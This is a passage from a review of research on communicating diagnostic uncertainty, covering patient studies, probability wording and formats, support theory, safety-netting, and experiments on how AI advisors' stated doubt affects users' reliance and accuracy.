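This result seems to support naming alternatives, but only weakly. All three doctors were uncertain, so the study doesn't show that a list does as well as a firm diagnosis. With only about 24 parents per vignette, it could reliably detect only large differences, of roughly 0.8 standard deviations. It could easily have missed a modest penalty for the list, or a modest gap between the list and the "most likely" diagnosis.

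Cox, Hatfield and colleagues (2025), in *To what extent should doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty with their patients?*, showed 111 members of the British public two videos, in random order, of a doctor speaking to the camera about either a headache or a change in bowel habit. The doctor expressed a good deal of uncertainty in one video and none in the other, and the rest of the consultation was the same. Seventy-one people (64%, 95% confidence interval 55% to 73%) preferred the more uncertain doctor, and 40 preferred the other.

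The uncertain doctor also worried people more, by 1.14 points on a ten-point scale. People rated their trust in that doctor 0.17 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance. The 99% confidence interval for the change in trust ran from a loss of 0.30 points to a gain of 0.65, so a large loss of trust is unlikely, at least for doctors who talk like the one in the videos.

People who preferred the uncertain doctor most often said they wanted to know more. Some found it reassuring to hear which illnesses the doctor had considered, and one said that the more certain doctor's video could send a patient home worrying about cancer precisely because the doctor hadn't mentioned it. One person who preferred the more certain doctor complained that the uncertain one "flip-flopped" between saying that nothing was wrong and saying that something might be. A few people preferred the uncertain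 doctor even though that doctor worried them more.

Admitting doubt reduced trust in the doctor in one study but not in the other. Sample size partly explains the difference. Bhise and colleagues compared small groups of different people, so a few unusually trusting parents in one group could shift its average. Each of Cox and colleagues' participants rated both videos, which removes most of that noise. But a small, noisy study is as likely to miss a real effect as to exaggerate one, so sample size alone can't explain why only one study found a loss of trust.

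The content of the videos probably matters more. Cox and colleagues' uncertain doctor openly admitted doubt, used the words "likely" and "unlikely", named alternatives, and explained more about the tests. If people dislike "I'm not sure" but like hearing what else the doctor considered, Bhise and colleagues would see a penalty for the first because they tested the two in separate vignettes, while in the videos the two effects would partly cancel out. This explanation also fits Gaertig and Simmons's findings, but people may simply have preferred the doctor who told them more. To find out, researchers would need four videos, one with both "I'm not sure" and the named alternatives, one with neither, and one with each alone.

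Watching both videos may also have made participants more likely to prefer the uncertain doctor. Someone who has just heard about a possible bleed on the brain will notice when the next doctor doesn't mention it, whereas a real patient sees one doctor and doesn't know what was left out. The participants were also unlike most patients. Two-thirds were over 50 and three-quarters had a degree, although Cox and colleagues found no sign that education affected the preference.

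Evidence from real practice is just as mixed. Dahm and colleagues reviewed a study of 550 patients in England that linked "I don't know", but not "let's see what happens", to lower confidence in the doctor. In another, of 100 American doctors, those who admitted ignorance to an actor playing a patient got no worse ratings from their real patients. In a third, of 43 consultations, patients were more satisfied when doctors admitted doubt, but only if the doctors also encouraged them, gave them information and treated them as partners. These are correlations, and doctors who say "I don't know" may have harder cases or different manners. Still, the results suggest that what a doctor adds to the admission matters at least as much as the admission.

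### Why doctors disclose or withhold

Britain's General Medical Council tells doctors to explain to patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. In *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*, Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) gave 36 hospital doctors four uncertain cases and asked them to speak to an interviewer as they would to a typical patient. In a case of probable irritable bowel syndrome, 47% of the doctors mentioned no other diagnosis, and half presented the syndrome as a definite answer. In another case, the doctor was about to test an anaemic woman for myeloma, a blood cancer. While 83% of the doctors named a harmless explanation for her anaemia, only 42% mentioned cancer. In a third case, a man had a sudden severe headache and a normal brain scan, and only one doctor said outright that such a scan can miss a bleed.

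Most doctors told the patient when to come back, but very few said this was because the diagnosis might be wrong. One of those few explained to the man with the headache that coming back would let the team check they hadn't missed anything.

In the interviews that followed, the doctors largely shared aims but disagreed about how to achieve them. Most thought naming an unlikely but serious disease would frighten patients, and some used "something sinister" as a gentler substitute for "cancer". A few thought silence was more frightening, because patients look up their symptoms or go home to relatives who ask about cancer. The doctors also disagreed about whether admitting doubt builds trust or destroys confidence. Some feared that patients who heard about false negatives would demand more scans, while one thought explaining the reasoning would help patients accept that they didn't need one.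 When patients were anxious, some doctors explained more and others explained less.

Cox and colleagues' videos tested several of these beliefs. The doctors who expected more worry were right, though the increase was modest. Those who expected trust to collapse were probably wrong. The effect on demand for extra scans remains unclear, because the estimated change in people's desire for more tests was small and its interval ran from a fall of 0.70 points to a rise of 1.31.

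Neither demographics nor a questionnaire about tolerance of uncertainty predicted which doctor in the videos people would prefer, so doctors may not be able to guess how much uncertainty a patient wants to hear about. They can ask patients how much they want to know. But patients can't easily ask about a possibility they have never heard of, and few people with a headache would think to ask whether a normal scan can miss a bleed.

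### A leaflet in six parts

A group led by Gordon Schiff at Harvard tried to give doctors something more definite to say. Khazen, Mirica and colleagues (2023), in *Developing a Framework and Electronic Tool for Communicating Diagnostic Uncertainty*, describe how the group interviewed doctors, patients and software experts and ended up with a one-page leaflet. The doctor dictates it aloud during the appointment, so that it serves as a script for the conversation as well as a record to take home. For the evening headache, its six parts might look like this:

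1. **Likely and less likely causes:** eye strain or tension, then dehydration, with carbon monoxide unlikely but dangerous.
2. **What to watch and do next:** note whether anyone else at home has headaches and whether yours stop when you go out, and fit an alarm.
3. **Expected improvement:** how soon rest and water should help, and when to stop waiting.
4. **Limits of the examination and tests:** a normal blood test taken hours after leaving the house doesn't rule out carbon monoxide.
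5. **Contact details:** whom to call, and which symptoms mean calling at once.
6. **Space for the patient:** questions, and anything the doctor didn't ask about.

The first draft was twice as long and used one side to explain that diagnosis is uncertain in general. Some of the 25 patients who commented on it thought this sounded like evasive legal caveats, although the group had meant to be honest. One said, "I want answers not excuses". The group cut most of the general explanation and kept what was specific to the patient. This fits the earlier test for evasiveness, since a paragraph about the uncertainty of medicine would read the same whatever the patient's symptoms.

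Two doctors then tried the final version with 15 patients, who all said it improved their care. This is weak evidence that the leaflet works, because both doctors had helped to design it and there was no comparison group. The pandemic ended plans for a larger trial. The patients who had complained about legal caveats weren't typical, because they came from patient organizations and many had experienced diagnostic errors. The leaflet is a sensible checklist, but nobody has yet shown that it changes what patients do.

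### Whether causing worry is wrong

If naming a serious possibility reliably worries people, a doctor needs a reason to do it. In *In Defence of Causing Patients to Worry*, Cox and Fritz (2025) argue that worry is not always a harm. They use the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which an event harms someone only if they would have been better off overall without it. Worry that leads a patient to return when the symptoms get worse may leave them better off, and Cox and Fritz call this appropriate worry. They consider worry harmful if it is out of proportion to the risk, if it stops someone functioning, or if there is nothing they can do about its cause.

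They then argue that disclosure can be justified even when it causes harmful worry, if the benefits outweigh the harm. A patient who knows what the doctor is considering can take part in decisions about tests and treatment. Silence can also do harm, because patients may already fear the disease the doctor isn't mentioning, or may take a provisional diagnosis as final. British guidance lets doctors withhold information in exceptional cases, under a doctrine called therapeutic privilege, but only to prevent serious harm, which means more than upsetting the patient.

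One objection is that mentioning an unlikely danger worries many people to benefit a few. If carbon monoxide has a 1 in 500 chance of causing the headache, 499 of every 500 people who hear about it will have worried for nothing. Cox and Fritz's distinction helps here. Someone who can buy an alarm can act on the worry cheaply and put much of it to rest if the alarm stays silent. Someone who hears only that a tumour is possible, with no sign to look for and no date for a review, may worry for months without being any safer. This is a further reason to name the precaution along with the danger.

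Cox and colleagues also argue that because most people (64%) prefer to hear about uncertainty, doctors who can't tell what a patient wants should err on the side of disclosure. That is a reasonable default, but the percentage doesn't show how strongly people hold their preferences. The majority's preference wouldn't be enough to justify disclosure if the minority suffered badly from the extra information and the majority only mildly liked having it.

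The case for appropriate worry depends largely on whether worried patients actually come back, and vignettes are a poor way to test this. In the video study, people's stated likelihood of returning if the symptoms persisted rose by 0.31 points after they watched the uncertain doctor, which could be chance. Most had already said they were very likely to return, so the scale left little room for an increase. Saying you would return is also easier than doing it. The participants had no headache, couldn't ask the doctor a question, and didn't have to take a morning off work or risk embarrassment in a waiting room.

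Ratings are no substitute for measuring behavior either. When Sah and colleagues let people see an adviser's errors, overconfidence lowered the adviser's credibility ratings but had no detectable effect on how far people moved towards the advice. Gaertig and Simmons did record real choices, but participants risked only a small bonus, not their health. A more direct test would follow patients after they go home with an uncertain diagnosis and count how many return when the warning signs appear, but Cox and Fritz report that research of this kind is lacking.

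## Experiments on wording, numbers and rare dangers

An advisor that mentions carbon monoxide still has to tell the user how likely it is, and readers disagree widely about what "unlikely" means. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what percentage the writers had in mind. Best estimates varied most for "unlikely" and "very unlikely", the words an advisor needs for a remote danger, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 13 for "likely" and "very likely". Wintle and colleagues suggest this is because "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening without saying what will happen instead, and because people seldom notice what fails to occur, so they get little practice at judging unlikely events.

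Professionals also disagree about what probability words mean. In *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 19 avalanche forecasters gave "likely" values from 8 to 64 out of 100 and "possible" values from 2 to 50. One forecaster's "likely" could therefore mean a smaller chance than a colleague's "possible". The forecasters' average for "likely" was 48, close to the average of 50 among 112 people who use avalanche forecasts.

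### Scales that fix the meaning of words

Some organizations define their probability words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which summarizes climate science for governments, has a seven-step scale. US intelligence analysts use another, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

| Term | Climate panel | US intelligence |
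|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain / almost certain | over 99% | 95–99% |
| Very likely | over 90% | 80–95% |
| Likely | over 66% | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not / roughly even chance | 33–66% | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | under 33% | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | under 10% | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely / almost no chance | under 1% | 1–5% |

A 1 in 500 chance of carbon monoxide is "exceptionally unlikely" on the climate scale and falls below the lowest range on the intelligence scale. In European medicine leaflets it would be "uncommon", because "rare" there means a risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

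Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers understand the climate panel's words as the panel intends. They gave 223 people at the University of Illinois 13 sentences about the climate and asked what probability the authors meant. One group saw only the words, and another could open the panel's table of definitions at any time. The other two saw a percentage range beside each word, either the panel's own or a narrower one.

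When the sentence contained no numbers, the median reader took both "unlikely" and "very unlikely" to mean 33%, although the panel uses "very unlikely" to mean less than 10%. With a range beside the words, the median fell to 24% for "unlikely" and 17% for "very unlikely". The median for "very likely" changed less, from 86% to 90%. Even with the ranges shown, 41% of estimates fell outside them, down from 53% without them.

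Awkward sentences might explain some of the errors. Budescu and his co-authors had rewritten some of the panel's sentences to balance the set, and three of the six with "unlikely" or "very unlikely" ended up with a double negative. In one, it was "very unlikely" that heat waves would not become more frequent. But the researchers found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same term.

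*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes the same pattern in a worldwide survey with almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people read the IPCC's statements as closer to 50% than the panel intended. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme words. Budescu also partly blames the scale itself. When he and his colleagues redrew its ranges to match how people ordinarily use the words, about 40% of estimates agreed with the scale, compared with 26% for the panel's version.

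Numbers help much less if readers have to look for them. Wintle and colleagues measured how much each reader's range for a word overlapped with the official US range. The overlap averaged 32% with words alone and 66% with the official range in brackets. It was only about 40% when readers had to click on a table or hover over the word to see the range, and more than half of those readers never did. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, objected that this measure penalizes readers whose range is narrower than the official one but lies inside it. They rescored the data without that penalty and got 51% for words alone and 82% for brackets, so brackets did better under both scoring methods.

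The US directive also bars analysts from stating their confidence and an event's likelihood in the same sentence, to avoid confusion. *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence* (Irwin and Mandel, 2022) found that a group of 41 intelligence analysts and a much larger lay sample both mixed up the two. About a quarter of the analysts and more than half of the lay readers gave inconsistent best estimates and bounds for "likely" and "unlikely". Most lay readers preferred numbers to words, while the analysts were about evenly split. An advisor that says "I'm fairly confident that carbon monoxide is unlikely" risks causing the same confusion.

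Sometimes the advisor should admit that its number is rough. In *The effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2022) gave 6,489 people an estimate of the death rate among people who tested positive for COVID-19. Those who read that the evidence was of low or uncertain quality trusted the estimate less and relied on it less in their decisions, whether or not they were also told the reason. Relying less on poor evidence is often sensible. But when recommending a carbon monoxide alarm, the advisor could add that it would recommend one even if the true risk were several times lower.

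### One small risk in four formats

The table below expresses the same illustrative risk in four ways.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Word | Carbon monoxide is an unlikely cause of headaches like yours. |
| Percentage | Carbon monoxide is the cause for 0.2% of people with headaches like yours. |
| Frequency | Of every 1,000 people with headaches like yours, 2 have them because of carbon monoxide. |
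| 1 in X | Carbon monoxide is the cause for 1 in 500 people with headaches like yours. |

*Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for writers of patient decision aids, advises naming the group that a number describes. A reader told only "Your chance is 0.2%" has to guess what it is 0.2% of. All three numerical versions here name the group.

Words can make a small risk seem far larger than it is. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment with 120 patients taking statins. Those who read that a side effect was "rare" estimated its probability at 18.0% on average, while those who saw the equivalent number estimated 2.1%. Even the second figure is far too high, since "rare" means at most 0.1%. The review also covers a trial with 339 people, in which combining words with numbers raised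 estimates for every side effect, although only four of the differences were statistically significant.

The trial's result may still be compatible with Budescu's advice to use both words and numbers, because he added numbers to words, while the trial added words to numbers. Both results make sense if numbers alone work best, the combination comes second, and words alone work worst. An advisor that wants the user to think of 2 in 1,000 should therefore say "2 in 1,000" and leave out "rare".

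Numerical format also affects how large a risk seems. In an experiment in *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, people perceived the same risk as higher when it was written as a ratio than as a percentage: 11 points higher for "x in 100", 13 for "x in 1,000", and 30 for "1 in x". The usual explanation for the first two differences is denominator neglect, in which readers notice the first number and pay too little attention to the second. Denominator neglect can't explain why "1 in 500" seems larger than "2 in 1,000", because its first number is smaller.

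Pighin, Savadori and colleagues, in *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, found in seven experiments that a risk seemed bigger and more alarming when written as 1 in 200 than as 5 in 1,000. Three of five later replications found no statistically significant difference. Pooling those five with the original experiments (1,131 participants in all) still showed an effect of 0.42 standard deviations, smaller than the first estimates. In the five experiments of *1-in-X bias*, with 975 people, the effect was 0.63 standard deviations when people rated the risk in words but only about 0.18 when they gave numbers. So "1 in X" may change how large a risk feels more than it changes the number people give it. Even so, it was the most common numerical format in a sample of 2,469 sentences about medical probabilities on the NHS website.

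An advisor could exploit this effect by saying "1 in 500" to get the user to buy an alarm and "0.2%" to calm them down. The COVID-19 paper suggests giving mainly percentages but adding a frequency for balance, because the two formats push perceptions in opposite directions.

Numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, helps with some of these problems. In Wintle and colleagues' experiment, more numerate readers agreed more with the official ranges (a correlation of 0.25). In *Too Worried to Judge*, less numerate people thought breast cancer more likely than more numerate people did. But numeracy made no difference to the 1-in-X effect in the replications, so an advisor shouldn't assume that a user who is good with numbers will be unaffected by it.

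### Doctors and conditional probabilities

Frequencies are most useful when a reader has to combine several probabilities. Few users could do the earlier calculation of the chance of a leak, which used odds and a likelihood ratio, but it is easy with counts of people. Of 1,000 users, 2 have a leak. When asked whether everyone else at home gets headaches too, 1 of those 2 says yes, as do about 5 of the other 998, so a user who says yes has a 1 in 6 chance of having a leak. Psychologists call counts that keep track of the whole group like this natural frequencies.

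*Beyond Fracture Probability*, a 2026 paper on explaining fracture risk, notes that doctors, too, often misjudge what a positive test means when they see conditional probabilities, and do much better with natural frequencies. In a 1998 experiment by Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer, 48 German doctors got 10% of such problems right with probabilities and 46% with natural frequencies. Since more than half of their answers were wrong even with natural frequencies, the advisor should do the arithmetic itself and give the result.

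### Comparisons with familiar risks

A 1 in 500 chance is roughly the chance of a coin landing heads nine times in a row. The evidence that comparisons like this help is weak. Pighin and her co-authors found that a verbal analogy did not reduce the 1-in-X effect, but an icon array, a grid of small figures with the affected ones in a different color, removed it. Pictures have drawbacks too. In *Too Worried to Judge*, less numerate people worried more about breast cancer than more numerate people when they saw icons (5.8 versus 4.8), but not when they saw natural frequencies.

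The COVID-19 paper also tested ways to put a risk in context. People found it more helpful to read about others who faced higher or lower risks from the same disease than to see the chances of unrelated dangers. For carbon monoxide, the advisor could compare a home with a recently serviced boiler and a working alarm with one where the boiler is old and two people have headaches. Unlike the coin, this comparison shows users which facts about their own home matter.

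### Fear, zero and tact

People can understand a probability and still ignore it. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls it probability neglect when people react to how bad an outcome would be and hardly at all to how likely it is. In a well-known 2001 experiment, Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee asked people what they would pay to avoid a painful electric shock. The median answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For a $20 loss, which is less frightening, the medians were $1 and $18. These payments were hypothetical, but they suggest that telling a frightened user "it's only 0.2%" may not calm them much.

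Some people treat small chances as zero, while others give them too much weight. In a 1993 laboratory study, Gary McClelland, William Schulze and Don Coursey had people bid for insurance against losing money. When the chance of a loss was 1%, many bid nothing and others bid far more than the expected loss, so the average bid was typical of few participants. A carbon monoxide warning will reach both kinds of people. An easy precaution suits both, since it gives frightened users something to do and takes little effort from those who think poisoning will never happen.

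People also interpret words like "possibly" differently depending on how severe the outcome is. In 2006, Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert asked people to interpret a doctor's statement that a patient would "possibly" develop a condition. People inferred a higher probability when the condition was deafness than when it was insomnia, and they more often thought the doctor was being tactful. A user who reads "it could possibly be carbon monoxide" might likewise suspect that the advisor is breaking bad news gently, and giving a number leaves less room for that suspicion.

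### When the unlikely event happens

If an advisor calls carbon monoxide unlikely and it turns out to be the cause, the user may conclude that the advisor was wrong, even though unlikely events sometimes happen. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark studied this reaction in a series of experiments by giving people forecasts in words, numbers or both, then telling them that the unlikely event had occurred. Forecasters who used only numbers lost the least credibility, whether they gave a single figure or a range.

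This may be partly because "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that the event won't happen. "A small chance" can describe the same probability but draws attention to the possibility that it will, so it looks less mistaken if the event occurs. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, compared the two kinds of phrase in eight experiments with 4,150 people. Participants thought scientists agreed less about outcomes described with negative terms such as "unlikely" than with positive terms such as "a small probability". That matters because apparent disagreement among experts was the most harmful kind of uncertainty in Gustafson and Rice's review.

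In earlier experiments on the same contrast, people trusted the positive wording more and blamed its user less when a decision went wrong, but they found the negative wording more useful for deciding. "Unlikely" may seem useful because it implies that no action is needed. If the advisor wants the user to fit an alarm, that implication is wrong, and "there is a small chance, about 2 in 1,000" is a better choice.

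### How a longer list changes belief

Even when every item on a list is true, the list can change how likely the reader thinks each explanation is. Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, explains how. They proposed that people judge a hypothesis by the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, which they called its support. The judged probability of hypothesis A rather than B is

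s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s is support. The theory adds that breaking a vague hypothesis into named parts tends to increase its total support, because the names bring to mind evidence the reader had overlooked. This is the unpacking effect.

Suppose a user with a headache gives "eye strain" and "something else" a support of 5 each, so eye strain gets 50%. The advisor then splits "something else" into tension (3), dehydration (2), carbon monoxide (1) and other causes (2). The alternatives now have a total support of 8, so eye strain falls to 5/13, or 38%, even though the user has learned nothing new about their headache.

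In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, Stanford students estimated the probability that a randomly chosen death had a natural cause, and their average was 58%. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and "other natural causes" separately, and their averages added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53% when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately. More than 90% of American deaths have natural causes, so judging the causes separately made the estimate for natural causes more accurate and the estimate for unnatural causes less accurate.

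Doctors also judge a group of possible diagnoses more likely when some of them are named individually. In 1995, Donald Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. One group assigned probabilities to two diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave the last option 50%. The other group's list also named three diagnoses that "none of the above" had covered for the first group. This group gave those three and the remaining possibilities a total of 69%, which left 31% for the original two, compared with 50% in the first group.

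The effect doesn't always appear. In 2004, Steven Sloman and colleagues asked people for a single probability for a whole category, with or without examples. Typical examples made no difference, and unusual ones lowered the estimate, the opposite of what support theory predicts. The effect may depend on people judging each item separately. If so, a ranked list with a probability for each cause could produce it, while the phrase "other causes, such as a brain tumor" might make the other causes as a group seem less likely. An advisor can guard against both errors by giving the total as well as the parts, for example "eye strain and tension together account for about nine in ten headaches like this one."

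### Safety-netting and when people come back

Probability words are easy to misread, so an advisor shouldn't rely on them alone to keep users safe. It can also use safety-netting, a term the British GP Roger Neighbour introduced in the 1980s. He suggested that doctors ask themselves what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then.

For the headache, the advisor would first explain that eye strain should improve within, say, a week of resting the eyes after work. It would then name the signs of carbon monoxide, such as confusion or headaches in other people at home, and match each sign to an action and a deadline. It would tell the user to leave the house and call for help immediately if anyone becomes confused, but to see a GP next week if the headaches merely continue. Finally, it would check that the user can follow the plan,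 since someone who can't get to a doctor next week needs a different one.

The advisor should also make clear that eye strain is only a provisional answer. *Diagnostic uncertainty in primary care* (Cox, Miller and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 16 studies, including interviews with 27 patients who had learned they had cancer after an emergency visit. Fear of cancer or of embarrassing tests may have encouraged some of them to hold on to a harmless diagnosis. In another study, GPs agreed that they should explain when a diagnosis is uncertain, but said that short appointments and patients who wanted "black and white answers" made this difficult. GPs in a third study said they felt less anxious when they shared a plan with patients. That may explain why doctors like safety-netting, but it doesn't show that patients return at the right time.

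A trial that Nick Francis and colleagues published in 2009 comes closer to testing this. It covered 558 children with respiratory infections at 61 general practices in England and Wales. At some practices, clinicians used a booklet to explain to parents how long such infections last and which signs should worry them. Within two weeks, 12.9% of the children in the booklet group had come back, compared with 16.2% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Clinicians in the booklet group prescribed antibiotics far less often at the first visit (19.5% versus 40.8%).

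Safety-netting aims to get seriously ill children to come back sooner and the others to stay at home, so even a clear fall in return visits wouldn't have shown that it worked. Serious illness is so rare among children with coughs that a trial would need many thousands of them to detect whether the seriously ill ones came back sooner.

Naming warning signs might also cause false alarms. In one trial described in the review of medicine leaflets, everyone took a placebo. Of those who read the standard, negative wording about side effects, 54.5% blamed the tablet for symptoms, compared with 39.2% of those who read a positive version. Similarly, a worried user could start to feel dizzy after reading that carbon monoxide causes dizziness. The advisor should therefore favor signs that worry can't easily produce, such as a partner's headaches or an alarm going off.

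## Experiments on AI advisors that state their uncertainty

When an AI advisor doesn't say how sure it is, users form their own impression, and they tend to credit it with more confidence than they would a person. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments. In most of them, people watched another agent make a series of choices and rated how confident it seemed from 0 to 100. In the first, 113 people watched an agent pick which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They believed a person was choosing in half of the trials and a robot in the other half, but the same formulas generated both agents' choices and response times. On average, they rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

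The gap was 9 points when the artificial agent was a "computer algorithm" with no picture, and 4 points when the agents chose which of two countries had more people. When the agents judged emotions from faces, there was no overall gap. Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people infer an agent's confidence from how skilled they expect it to be, so they showed participants two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. When the two later performed equally well, participants still rated the one that had been more accurate as more confident (59 versus 55). In another experiment, participants made a choice and then saw advice that sometimes contradicted it. They switched more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

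None of these agents was a chatbot, and none explained its choices. Colombatto and Fleming also registered their plans for five of the experiments between late 2022 and spring 2023, when most people had little experience of chatbots' mistakes. Still, people took the agents' quick responses as a sign of confidence, and they may well do the same with chatbots, even though a chatbot can produce a wrong diagnosis as quickly as a right one.

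Chatbots' explanations don't help users much in judging whether an answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared users' estimates of the chance that an answer was right with the probabilities that models assigned internally to their own answers. The 301 participants made their estimates after seeing a question and the model's explanation. The three models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini) are now old. On multiple-choice questions, participants generally overestimated the chance that the answer was right.

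The models' internal probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than participants' estimates did. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the models had assigned the higher probability to the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Participants had given it the higher estimate only about 59% or 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident and when the explanation was longer, although longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The ranked reply to the headache question might therefore gain some credibility just from being long.

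Steyvers and colleagues simulated an advisor whose wording matched the model's internal confidence by discarding users' estimates for explanations where it didn't. For example, they kept an estimate for an "I am not sure" explanation only if the model's probability was low. In the remaining estimates, users came closer to the model's real accuracy and were better at spotting wrong answers. However, each participant had seen both matched and mismatched wording, so nobody had the chance to get used to an advisor whose wording reliably matched its confidence.

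The matched wording didn't improve participants' own answers either, because they could tell that an answer was unreliable but didn't know enough to find a better one. On the multiple-choice questions, 82% of their answers agreed with the model's. When they disagreed with the model, they were right 33% of the time, and the model was right 39% of the time.

### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

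In a 2023 experiment reported in *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested whether it matters who or what seems to be uncertain. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and kept 404 of 656 responses after excluding people who failed quality checks. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions that few lay people could answer unaided, and could use any resources, including the web.

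Kim and colleagues randomly assigned participants to four groups, three of which also saw answers from a fictional search engine called "AI system A". The answers actually came from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, and the researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong. One group saw the answers with no expressions of doubt. For a second group, half of the answers began with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me that", and for a third, half began with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The fourth group saw no AI answers. The researchers chose at random which answers expressed doubt, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were wrong.

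| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer agreed with the AI's | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer correct | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 89% | 90% | 89% | 78% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 33% | 48% | 40% | 65% |
| Belief that the system is trustworthy (1–5) | 3.90 | 3.86 | 4.00 | – |
| Wish to use the system (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

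First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement with the system and raised accuracy, compared with answers that expressed no doubt. Impersonal doubt had effects in the same direction, but they could be due to chance. The two wordings differed significantly from each other only in how much people wanted to use the system, so the results don't show that first-person doubt works better. People were less willing to use the system when it expressed doubt in the first person, and one participant complained that it was "very non-committal". Gaertig and Simmons found a similar dislike of human advisers who say "I am not sure". Neither wording significantly changed how trustworthy people thought the system was.

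The results for individual answers suggest the two wordings may work differently. In the impersonal group, participants agreed with 85% of the plain answers and 71% of those that expressed doubt. In the first-person group, the drop was smaller, from 80% to 73%, and could be due to chance. Perhaps "I'm not sure" made people warier of everything the system said, while "it's not clear" mostly affected the answer it was attached to. Participants' explanations fit this guess. In the first-person group, 21% attributed the doubt to the AI's limitations, compared with 7% in the impersonal group, where more people blamed a hard question or conflicting information. A few participants thought the system was protecting itself from blame.

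General wariness helped in this experiment because the system was wrong half the time, but it could do harm with a more accurate advisor. In the impersonal group, attaching doubt to an answer raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 12 when the AI was right. If the effects stayed the same but the advisor was right nine times out of ten, attaching doubt to answers at random would lower users' accuracy on those answers by about 9 points (0.1 × 15 − 0.9 × 12). So the more accurate an advisor is, the more important it is that it expresses doubt about the answers that are wrong.

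Kim and colleagues warned against generalizing too far from one short session in which the AI's stated doubts were poorly calibrated. Later experiments have varied where the AI states its doubt, what the doubt prompts users to do, and whether it matches the AI's accuracy.

### Doubt about an answer, a step or a word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether it helps to show users which part of a reply is doubtful. They followed much of Kim and colleagues' design, with 192 participants and eight medical questions, and used answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. A quarter of the participants saw no information about uncertainty. The others saw one of three displays:

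- a bar with one uncertainty score for the whole answer
- a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each
- red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability

Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73% of questions. The diagram didn't change agreement, but participants who saw it did less outside checking. They opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group without uncertainty information, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. They were still less confident in their final answers (3.96 versus 4.25 out of 5). The single score also lowered confidence but had no significant effect on agreement. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

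Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. However, people who saw it were no more accurate and not significantly faster than those who saw no uncertainty information. The three displays also looked very different and used different methods to calculate uncertainty, which the researchers considered unavoidable. Something about the diagram other than its level of detail could therefore have discouraged checking.

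A more basic problem with shading words is that a word can have a low probability just because the same point could have been worded differently. For example, the probability might be split between "eye strain" and "tired eyes" even when there is no doubt about the diagnosis. People may have agreed more because they read the unshaded parts as confirmed, though the experiment didn't test this. Shading also can't flag a possibility that the reply leaves out, such as carbon monoxide.

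A plain sentence may be better at getting people to check. In Kim and colleagues' first-person group, participants reported searching the web for 34% of the answers that began with an expression of doubt and 23% of the others. In *Keeping Agents Honest*, Asisof, Sou and Nißen (2026) argue that designers should treat checking as part of using an AI agent and encourage it with cues such as "I'm not sure…". They studied checking in an online experiment with 196 people and a field study with 145, and found positive effects on users' experience.

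People who checked using the agent's own explanations reported less trust and reliance than those who consulted information sources, but they found the process smoother. An explanation from the same agent can repeat its mistake, so the easier check isn't necessarily better.

Users may also need help deciding what to check. In *U-Lens* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 12 people read long AI-generated texts and marked anything that seemed doubtful. This was difficult, and one reader couldn't tell whether they were uncertain about a passage. People who knew little about a subject often felt unsure of the whole text and didn't question particular points.

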